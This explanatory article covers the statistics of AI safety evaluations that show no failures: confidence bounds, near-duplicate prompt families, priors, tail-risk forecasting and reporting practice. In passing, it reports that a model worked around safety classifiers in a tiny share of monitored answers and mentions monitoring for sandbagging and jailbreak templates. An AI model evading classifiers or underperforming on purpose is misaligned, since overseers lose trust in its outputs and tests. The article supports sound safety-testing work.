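# Judging claims that an AI model never fails when test prompts are near-duplicates

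## What a test with no failures shows when the prompts are independent

Developers of AI language models and outside evaluators often look for unwanted behavior by running a model on a list of prompts, the texts that a user would send it. They apply a scoring rule, such as a rubric for a human grader or written instructions for a second model, to mark each answer as allowed or disallowed, and then count the disallowed ones. Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and regulators have begun to rely on them.

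A failure is an answer that the scoring rule counts as disallowed, and a clean run is a test in which the tester observed no failures. A careful report of a clean run does not claim that the model never produces the disallowed output. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its internal monitoring of its model Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), which describes the result of a search. In the same passage, it reported that some other misbehavior, such as working around safety classifiers, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored answers. A test of 500 prompts would miss behavior that rare about 95 times in 100.

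### The chance of a clean run

The failure rate, p, is the share of the model's answers that would be failures if it were run on every prompt the claim concerns. The model may fail every time on a few prompts, occasionally on others and never on most, and p is the average over all of them. One answer to a randomly drawn prompt passes with probability 1 − p. Two independent draws both pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

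A model with a failure rate p of 1% has a 37% chance of completing a test of 100 independent prompts without a failure.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how three small language models explained failures in a software tool they used repeatedly. A program made the tool fail at random, at eight set rates from 20% down to 0.01%. At the three lowest rates, 0.1% and below, none of the 90 runs had a failure even though the true rate was always above zero, so Mao had to build a second experiment with guaranteed failures.

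The same arithmetic applies to repeated answers to a single prompt, since a model usually picks its words partly at random. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. For 4,923 of the prompts, the five answers contained no failures. In a separate run of 150 answers per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 produced at least one failure. The overall share of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, so five answers per prompt were enough to measure the average but far too few to identify the harmless prompts. A limit on p is a limit on that average, and the model may still fail often on individual prompts.

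### The 95% upper bound

When a test of n prompts produces no failures, estimating the failure rate as 0/n, or zero, can badly distort later calculations. *The First Positive*, on medical testing, considers a condition that one person in 250,000 has and a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 trials. Every positive result is correct if the false-positive rate is zero, but only 4.9% are correct if the rate is one in 13,000.

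The textbook margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of (estimate × (1 − estimate) / n). When a test has no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, so the margin is also zero and doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for clinical researchers, recommends the exact binomial calculation instead.

That calculation starts from the possible values of p and works out how often each would produce a clean run. High values would do so very rarely, and the convention is to discard those that would do so less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

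95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of the same equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". This approximation is slightly higher than the exact bound, but the difference matters only for small n.

| Prompts, all clean | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Chance of a clean run if p = 1% | Chance of a clean run if p = 0.1% |
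|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.1426% | 0.1429% | under 0.1% | 12% |

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave the exact method for any number of failures, and the formula above is its one-sided limit for zero failures. Their interval is by far the most widely used exact interval, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), and some regulators insist on exact intervals because their real error rate never exceeds the stated one. Hanley and Lippman-Hand treated the zero case in 1983. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Some surgeons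 were later claiming zero mortality for series of endoscopic operations, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered them 3/n as the maximum risk for series of more than 30 patients.

Kaur calculates the bound for AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, and for a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. With no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.57%, or one in 174. With none in 2,100, it would be 0.14%, or one in 701. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper and Pearson's method to the probability of harmful output and notes a limitation, which is that the lower limit is zero when no samples are harmful. A clean run of 520 is therefore compatible with a model that never fails and with one that fails on one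 answer in 200.

Anyone planning a test can solve the equation for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Srivastava (2026) lists the results in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to authorize an AI system: 29 clean trials bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. Making the bound ten times tighter takes about ten times as many prompts. Srivastava cautions that "a bound is not a measurement", so a clean run of 29 doesn't suggest that the true rate is near 10%, only that the test was too small to exclude such a rate. Srivastava therefore recommends setting the tolerable rate first and deriving the size of the test from it.

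Published upper bounds for the same result sometimes differ because some papers report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, while a one-sided 95% bound allows 5%. For zero failures in 60 trials, the upper bound is 6.0% in Srivastava's two-sided example and 4.9% with a one-sided bound.

### What "95% confidence" refers to

Clopper and Pearson defined confidence as the specified percentage of many samples for which the calculated limits contain the true proportion. This percentage describes how often the method is right over many tests, so applying it to a single test with no failures can be misleading.

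Suppose 100 teams each test 520 prompts on a model whose true failure rate is 0.6%. About four teams will see no failures, and each will wrongly report that the rate is at most 0.57%. The other 96 will see at least one failure and report a correct limit, because even one failure in 520 gives an upper limit of about 0.9%. The method is therefore wrong in fewer than 5% of the tests, as intended, even though it is wrong in every test with no failures.

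So the result does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software that flags AI-written text, where a failure is a false alert on a human author. The paper proves the zero-failure formula, also gets 2,995, and warns that the limit gives neither a probability for the rate nor a prediction of zero errors. A model whose failure rate equaled the bound would fail on about three of the next 520 prompts.

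Assigning a probability to p itself requires a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test, and the answer depends on that prior. After 100 clean prompts, a flat prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.9%. Jeffreys's prior, which is equally standard but puts more weight near zero and one, gives a 95% probability that it is below 1.9%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects that such supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, and argues for using a prior based on what is known. That is sensible where relevant knowledge exists. A more modest advantage of the confidence bound is that two people with the same clean run will compute the same number.

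Mandap and colleagues also require the tester to fix the number of trials before seeing any outcome. A team that checks results as they come in and stops when they look good needs a sequential method instead.

### What the formula takes for granted

The arithmetic is exact if the trials are independent, the prompts are drawn from the population the claim is about, and the scoring is correct.

The effect of scoring errors is the easiest to quantify. In Broadwater and Broadwater, one of the two authors graded 200 answers without seeing the automated scorer's labels, and the scorer caught 76% of the answers that the human called failures. With a scorer like that, a clean run bounds only the rate of *detected* failures. The bound on all failures is the original bound divided by 0.76, so 0.57% becomes 0.76%. This correction assumes that the scorer catches the same share of the failures being tested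 for, and it could easily be worse at spotting an unfamiliar kind. The measured failure rate also depends on the instructions given to a scoring model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of those instructions with one scoring model, and the harmful-response rate for the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Because a failure rate always depends on a scoring rule, a bound is meaningful only when it is reported with the rule that produced it.

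The population assumption is strict. A test with no failures on one kind of prompt sets no limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless there is some further reason to think the two rates are related.

Testers can easily make trials independent when they generate them by machine. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies AI control policies with the Clopper-Pearson interval, draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode so that the trials are independent. People who write test prompts rarely work this way. They tend to start with a modest number of requests or templates and produce variations of them.

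### Ten paraphrases of one request

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model helps with fraud. The tester asks it to write an email that poses as a bank and asks for the customer's password, then rewords the request nine times, making it more polite or more blunt or changing the order of the details. The model refuses all ten versions.

Each prompt goes into a fresh conversation, so no answer can influence another. The results are still dependent because the prompts are all wordings of the same scam. If the model's training covered that scam, the model will probably refuse every wording, and if the training missed it, the model will probably comply with several.

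In the extreme case, the ten wordings always share one outcome. If the model fails on 10% of all fraud requests, ten unrelated fraud requests would produce no failures with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. The ten paraphrases would produce no failures with probability 90%, the same as a single request. Someone who puts n = 10 into the formula gets an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. But the test contained only one independent trial, and the bound for n = 1 is 95%, so the test rules out only failure rates above 95%.

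Prompts like these, similar enough that the model tends to pass or fail them together, form a prompt family. Translations of one request also form a family, as do copies of a template with different names filled in. The within-family correlation, ρ (rho), measures how strongly the outcomes in a family are related, from 0, where they are independent, to 1, where the model passes every prompt or fails every prompt. If two prompts in a family each have failure probability p, the model passes both with probability (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, that is 81% when ρ is 0, 85.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 90% when ρ is 1.

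What counts as a family of prompts depends on the claim being tested. Ten randomly chosen wordings of this one bank email count as ten independent trials if the claim is only about wordings of that email, but as roughly one trial if it is about fraud in general.

Real families need not behave as uniformly as the extreme case. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) assembled about 10,000 prompts in tight clusters of paraphrases to study cases in which a model accepts one harmless phrasing and refuses a near-equivalent one. Its designers built the clusters to provoke such splits, so the clusters are good evidence that ρ can be below 1 but poor evidence of its usual size. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked at existing test sets and concluded that near-duplicates add little information beyond the first prompt of a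 cluster. They estimated that the usual practice of counting every prompt overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. These figures come from four sets of attack prompts and two small models, so the range may well differ elsewhere.

As Kaur points out, any ρ above zero raises the probability of a run with no failures above (1 − p)^n, so the 3/n bound is too low. The size of the error depends on both ρ and the size of the families. The design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate, combines the two.

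## Turning "never" into a claim that a test can support

A never-fail claim is a claim that a model never produces a given disallowed output. People who make such claims often don't specify which prompts and uses they mean. "The model never writes phishing emails" could be about every prompt that anyone could type, or only about one prompt bank, which is a finite, listed collection from which testers draw their test sets. It could also be a prediction that nothing will go wrong in the next million uses, or mean only that failures are very rare. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is good evidence that failures are fairly rare, but almost no evidence that the model would pass on every possible prompt.

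| Claim | What refutes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt: no possible prompt elicits the output | One failure on any prompt | A reason why the output is impossible; no finite test is enough |
| Bank: none of the N prompts in a bank elicits it | One failure on a prompt in the bank | Clean answers to nearly all N prompts, repeated if answers vary |
| Next N: it will not happen in the next N uses | One failure among those uses | A clean run much longer than N, on prompts like those that users will send |
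| Rate: the failure rate is below r | Enough failures to put the lower confidence limit above r | An upper confidence limit below r |

One failure disproves the any-prompt claim, however strange the prompt. For a bare language model, the claim is usually false for a technical reason too. At each step the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the standard formula never gives a word exactly zero. If the software then picks at random from the whole list, every possible text has some chance of appearing. Support for the claim has to come from outside the test, such as from a filter that deletes a particular string before the user sees it.

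A claim about a model's failure rate can still be true after the model fails a test. If a model fails one of 2,100 independent prompts, the lower and upper one-sided 95% limits on its failure rate are about one in 41,000 and 0.23%. That result contradicts "less than one in a million" and supports "less than 0.3%".

### Failure probability for a prompt, a family and a class

The conditional failure probability of a prompt is the chance that the model's answer to it is a failure. For a prompt family, it is the average over the family's wordings, and for a class such as fraud requests, the average over all prompts in the class. These averages should weight each prompt by how often users send it.

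A low average failure probability can hide prompts that fail often. Suppose a class of 1,000 fraud requests has an average failure probability of 0.5%. Every prompt could fail once in 200 answers, or ten prompts could fail half the time while the other 990 never fail. A tester who picks 100 of the prompts at random and collects one answer to each has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures in either case, so this test can't distinguish them. A user who sends one of the ten bad prompts three times, however, has an 88% chance of at least one failure, compared with 1.5% if the risk is spread evenly. If those ten prompts are all wordings of one request, that family has a failure probability of 50% inside a class that averages 0.5%.

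In Broadwater and Broadwater's test data, the failures were concentrated in a small share of the prompts. Besides Qwen 2.5 7B, they tested a second open model, Gemma 3n E4B, which gave unsafe answers 0.63% of the time. In the run with five answers per prompt, only 84 of the 5,694 prompts produced a failure. The published rates imply that those 84 prompts failed in about 43% of their answers, a somewhat inflated figure because a prompt had to fail at least once in five tries to be counted. In the longer run, with 150 answers per prompt, 290 prompts failed at least once, and those prompts failed in about 12% of their answers.

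### Repeated answers to one prompt

Qwen's average unsafe rate was almost the same in both runs, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 with five answers per prompt to 1,554 with 150. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing no failures in five answers and a 22% chance of producing none in 150. Such prompts add little to the average, so it barely changes when a longer run reveals them.

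A prompt that passes 150 times could still have a failure probability as high as 2%. Broadwater and Broadwater collected the 150 answers in a separate run instead of extending the shorter one, and seven Qwen prompts that had failed within five answers in the shorter run then passed all 150 times.

Longer runs also give the automated scorer more chances to be wrong. In the 200-answer check, a human grader accepted 19% of the answers that the scorer had flagged. One wrongly flagged answer in 150 is enough to put a prompt on the failing list, so part of the rise from 771 to 1,554 may come from scorer errors.

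In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected far more answers, 10,000 for each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when it gave a single answer, choosing the most likely word at each step. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it failed at least once on 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the most robust of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Scoring errors matter even more with this many answers. A scorer that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of safe prompts as failing. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer can err, so the 74% is best read as an upper estimate.

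Collecting 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of computation, so they also offer a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations until it complies more often, and sample answers from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure probability with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

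Because this estimate takes less compute, Angell and colleagues could compare wordings. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no tricks to get around refusals. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had a failure probability of about one in a million on the original wording and 19% on the worst rewording. That rewording alone raises the family's average to at least 0.7%, thousands of times the original's failure probability. This is an extreme case, since it takes the highest of 25 estimates, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common, so a prompt's own failure probability is a poor guide to its family's.

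Similar prompts still share some of their risk. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts with five clean answers by their similarity to prompts that had already failed. The top tenth held 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen, and 1.7 times as many for Gemma.

Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero evidently does not remove failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, measured a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. The 5.5% could come from a few prompts that fail every time as easily as from variation between answers to the same prompt. Treating repeated answers as independent is an approximation. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*,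 warns that conditions on the provider's servers could make answers correlated, which would make the error margins too narrow.

### Every prompt in a bank

A tester who runs only a sample of the bank can say little about the rest, even though a bank claim covers a finite set of prompts.

Suppose that exactly one prompt in a bank of N is bad and that it always fails. The tester picks n prompts at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − 1, n) of them leave out the bad prompt, so the chance of missing it is

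C(N − 1, n) / C(N, n) = (N − n)/N = 1 − n/N.

Suppose a tester declares the whole bank free of failures whenever a sample contains none. If the bank has one bad prompt, the tester is wrong with probability 1 − n/N, where n/N is the fraction of the bank in the sample. Confidence is the share of the time that a method is guaranteed to be right, so confidence that the bank has no failures cannot exceed n/N. Wright (1990) published this limit in *When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample* for statisticians whose clients wanted to declare a whole population free of defects.

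For the 5,694-prompt bank in Broadwater and Broadwater's study, a random sample of 520 with no failures supports the claim "no prompt in the bank fails" with at most 9% confidence. Reaching 95% would take 5,410 prompts, so the tester may as well run them all. The same sample is useful for the weaker claim that fewer than 50 prompts always fail. It supports that claim with over 99% confidence, because if 50 prompts always failed, the sample would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

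The limit applies whether or not the bank contains near-duplicates, because in the worst case only one prompt fails. Testing one prompt from each family would be enough to rule out failures if all the prompts in a family passed or failed together, but the rewordings in Angell and colleagues show why it is unsafe to rely on that.

Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a probability for each possible state of the bank, gives nearly the same answer. If every number of bad prompts from 0 to N is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the whole bank is clean after n clean prompts is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is again 9% for 520 prompts out of 5,694. Zabell (1989) traces interest in this formula to an analysis by the philosopher C. D. Broad. People at the time saw the result as a serious setback for attempts to justify general laws by counting instances.

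### The next N uses

The formula for a clean test also applies to future uses. If they are independent, the probability that the next N are all free of failures is (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of no failures in a million uses, p must be below about one in 19.5 million. A clean run of 520 prompts only gives an upper bound of 0.57% on p, and at that rate a million uses without a failure is practically impossible.

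The tester doesn't know p, but can average over its possible values. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test, the weight of each rate after n clean prompts is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The average of (1 − p)^N under those weights is

∫(1 − p)^(n+N) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

For N = 1, this is Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession for the case where every trial has succeeded. After 520 clean prompts, the chance that the next use is clean is 521/522, or 99.8%. The chance that the next 520 are all clean is 521/1,041, or 50%. For the next million, it is 521/1,000,521, or about one in 1,920. So a clean run gives a roughly even chance that the same number of further uses will all be clean. A 95% chance of a million clean uses would require about 19 million clean prompts.

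This assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will send. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and every wording of a request had the same outcome, n would be 52. The chance that the next 520 independent requests are clean would then drop from 50% to 9%.

Safety engineers often build confidence in a long period of operation in stages. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that aircraft certifiers initially need enough confidence only for, say, the first six months of a small fleet. The record from those months then supports confidence in a longer period with more aircraft. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

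Under the uniform prior, a team with 520 clean prompts that wants a 90% chance of success at each stage could allow 57 further uses, then about 64, and so on. It would need about 72 stages to reach a million uses. The chance of passing all of them is 0.9^72, or roughly one in 2,000, as before. Staging doesn't make a million uses without a failure more likely, but it lets the team stop after the first failure, when few people have been exposed.

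### Giving weight to a rate of exactly zero

Many statisticians dislike one consequence of the uniform prior. Because it spreads probability over a continuous range, it gives zero probability to p being exactly zero, and no number of clean prompts can change that. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* calls this "a denial without evidence that a general law is ever true". According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the biologist Haldane proposed a rule that gives a general law a positive probability, and the physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed essentially the same rule a year later for finite populations. Jeffreys had worked on the problem earlier with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, and they addressed it by setting aside some prior probability for the law itself.

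Call the weight on p = 0 before the test w, and spread the remaining 1 − w uniformly. A model that never fails is certain to produce a clean run, while the uniform part produces one with probability 1/(n + 1). The weight on exactly zero after n clean prompts is therefore

w / (w + (1 − w)/(n + 1)).

With w at one half this simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + 2), as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives. After 520 clean prompts, that prior gives a 99.8% probability that the model never fails at all. The chance that the next N uses are clean becomes

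(w + (1 − w)/(n + N + 1)) / (w + (1 − w)/(n + 1)).

The table applies this to 520 clean prompts. The last column keeps the same weight on zero but replaces the uniform part with the nonzero failure rate that makes a million clean prompts least likely.

| Weight on exactly zero before the test | Next 520 clean | Next million clean | Next million clean, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.05% | 0% |
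| 0.1% | 67% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 84% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 50.1% |

Putting a weight of only 1% on a failure rate of exactly zero raises the chance of a million clean uses from one in 1,920 to 84%. The uniform part puts almost no probability on rates that are tiny but above zero, so after 520 clean prompts have made the larger rates implausible, exactly zero is nearly the only candidate left. In the worst case, the remaining probability is on a small rate instead. When w is one half, that rate is about one in 120,000, which a test of 520 prompts would almost never detect and a million uses almost certainly would. The clean test then raises the chance of a million clean uses from 50% to only 50.1%.

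This worst-case approach comes from software reliability, where it is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and uses the least favorable prior that agrees with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how many more clean uses this can require. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean uses justify a 99% chance that the next 46 will be clean. When they kept only a few facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the requirement rose to 46,861. A failure also reduces confidence far more than it would under the uniform prior. It rules out a failure rate of zero, and if the assessor has stated no other belief about the rate, the worst-case chance of future success falls to zero.

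Whether anyone can justify a positive w depends on the system. Jeffreys had in mind populations that are uniform because of some general rule, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) explains, and some conventional software might qualify. Rushby and colleagues argue that the inspections behind aircraft certification are best understood as evidence that a program has no serious faults. They write the chance of surviving n uses as

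P(fault-free) + (1 − P(fault-free)) × (1 − f)^n,

where f is the failure probability of a faulty program. The first term is a floor that does not shrink as n grows. To put a number on it, they propose asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail, or counting approved systems that never have. They admit that both approaches have weaknesses, and their paper is a plan for experiments, with no results yet.

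The argument is much harder to make for a language model. No one inspects its weights line by line, and the formula that turns its calculations into word probabilities does not produce exact zeros. Angell and colleagues also found failures in their 10,000-answer runs on many prompts that had looked safe. A filter that mechanically blocks a string could justify a large w for that string, but good behavior in earlier tests could not, because a very low failure rate would explain it just as well. Anyone who uses a positive w should give the reason for it and also report the result with w set to zero.

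### Forecasting from test scale to deployment scale

The formulas so far use only the number of failures, which is zero in a clean run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same prompts by measuring each one's conditional failure probability, which they call its elicitation probability. This distinguishes a prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers from one that fails once in a billion, though both will usually look clean.

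Their method first converts each probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q. It then ranks the m test prompts by score. About i/m of all prompts should score at least as high as the i-th highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that near the top the logarithm of this share falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises:

log(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

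Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score at which the share reaches 1/n is the forecast for the worst of n deployment prompts. The fitted tail also gives the chance of at least one failure across n uses, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − q) over the prompts.

To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they counted one fixed sentence of instructions as the failure because they could compute its probability without sampling answers. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that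 fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

Those results are good for a method that can work from a test with no failures, but an average error of a factor of 50 is too large to support a precise rate claim. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. All the queries for a substance came from one instruction to one model, so many were probably near-duplicates. This isn't a problem for forecasting results on more queries from the same generator, but we don't know how accurate the forecasts would be for other kinds of requests.

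Near-duplicates distort the forecast when the test set is more repetitive than deployment. Suppose the highest failure probability among 1,000 test prompts is 1.1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. A line through those two points, a simplification of the ten-point fit, forecasts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about 15% of the time. If the top ten are instead paraphrases of one request, with probabilities between 1.0% and 1.1%, the line becomes almost vertical and the forecast drops to 1.3%. The highest probability hasn't changed, but the paraphrases make it look as if testing more prompts would barely raise it. Real paraphrases may vary more, as the Grok-3 rewordings did. The line then describes variation within one request and is of little use for predicting failures on new ones.

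There is a second error in the same direction. If 1,000 prompts are really 100 requests in ten wordings each, the top score is roughly a one-in-100 event, but the fit treats it as one in 1,000.

### What later work has changed

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any answer that the scorer counts as harmful. Their forecasts of the worst case on unseen prompts were close to the truth. But the 7,725 prompts in that test were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the researchers split them at random, using 30% for evaluation and 70% to represent deployment. On average, seven or eight wordings of each request landed in the evaluation set, and a given request had about a one in 7,500 chance of having none there. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast the worst case on new wordings of familiar requests. Splitting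 by request would have been a harder test and closer to what a developer faces.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events too rare for ordinary sampling, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in very small models. Some existing estimators search for a prompt that triggers the event and return exactly zero when they find none, which repeats the mistake of reading 0/n as a rate of zero. Standard error measures cannot score an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu built one that can. Their measure also lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates, and the best estimator depended on that choice. When the penalty for underestimates was heavy, an older method that tends to overestimate could beat their new estimator.

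The most serious challenge to the straight-line forecast comes from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an offensive first word as a failure, and it was too low for all eleven models tested. They divide the error into three parts. Random noise in the top scores usually pushes the forecast up, and curvature in the tail can push it either way. The third part comes from rare, risky kinds of prompt that appear in deployment but not in the test set, and it always pushes the forecast down. No forecaster can correct this third part from the test scores alone if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

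Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores fall where the line predicts. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

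The password game also shows that a forecast can get worse when the test prompts and deployment prompts come from different families. Most of the game's prompts came from four families of templates for getting around refusals. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast for the untrained model rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

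## Finding which test prompts are near-duplicates

The researchers knew which template had produced each prompt in the password game, so they could sort the prompts into families without comparing any text. Testers who inherit a list of prompts often have to work out the families themselves. The most reliable evidence is a record of how the list was built. Testers can then compare the texts to find families that the record misses, and use other models' failures to check whether the prompts in a group pass and fail together.

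### How the prompts were made

Every method of producing variations starts from a source that can label the family, such as a template, the original text of a translation, the document used to write a batch of questions, or the seed request that a model reworded. A tester who saves that label with each prompt has already done most of the grouping.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, shows how much such a label can matter. Its questions are drawn from a set of maintenance rules, about 45 per rule. When each rule is treated as a family, the within-family correlation ρ averages 0.896 across 30 models. The design effect is then 1 + 44 × 0.896, or about 40, so roughly 5,000 questions carry as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly, the margin of error grows from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. These failures are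 wrong answers to technical questions, so the correlation may not be the same in safety tests.

A prompt can also have more than one family label. If a tester puts 40 different requests into the same role-play template, each prompt belongs to one family by request and another by template. Saving both labels is useful because nobody knows in advance whether the model will react to the request or the template.

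Human attackers who adapt as they go also need a label. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

### Prompts or answers as the unit

Answers to the same prompt form the most closely related family. Ten of them count as about ten trials when estimating that prompt's own failure probability, but extra answers soon add little to an estimate of the failure rate over a class of prompts. For that estimate, m answers to one prompt count as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same prompt. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large m is.

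That ceiling can be very low. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged the same response ten times for correctness. The ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and its instructions. For one model, going from ten judgments to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

Testers should also check that repeated answers were generated separately. If a server stores an answer and returns it again, the tester counts one answer many times. Before counting failures, Broadwater confirmed that every combination of model, prompt and temperature had produced 100 separate samples.

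When a report counts failures by prompt but the test samples several answers to each prompt, readers may be unable to calculate the failure rate per answer. Anthropic's 2023 safety test of its model Claude 2 is an example. According to Kaur, the model card, a document that a developer publishes about a model, describes 328 prompts. On four of them, Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers. The rate per answer matters most to users, because answers are what they receive, and nobody can calculate it from the card.

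If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. If the flag depended on an average over the five answers, that range no longer holds, because some of the other 324 prompts may have produced harmful answers too. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its answers, which Kaur calls a description in words of within-prompt correlation.

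Even the 328 prompts may not be independent. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that the prompts included some common jailbreaks, wordings people share online to get around a model's refusals. If several prompts used the same jailbreak, they formed a family, and the interval of 0.33% to 3.09% is too narrow.

A ratio alone doesn't show whether failures were counted by prompt or by answer. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Claude 2*, that the new model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on an internal set of harmful prompts. A model that fails on half as many prompts, but twice as often on each, is twice as good by prompt and no better by answer. Kaur recommends publishing the number of failures and the number of trials in the same unit, along with the number of answers per prompt, all of which Anthropic would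 have had.

### Comparing the texts

The simplest text comparison looks for shared strings of characters. The tester puts both prompts in lower case, removes the spaces and cuts each into shingles, which are overlapping strings of a fixed length. The Jaccard similarity is the number of different shingles that the two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

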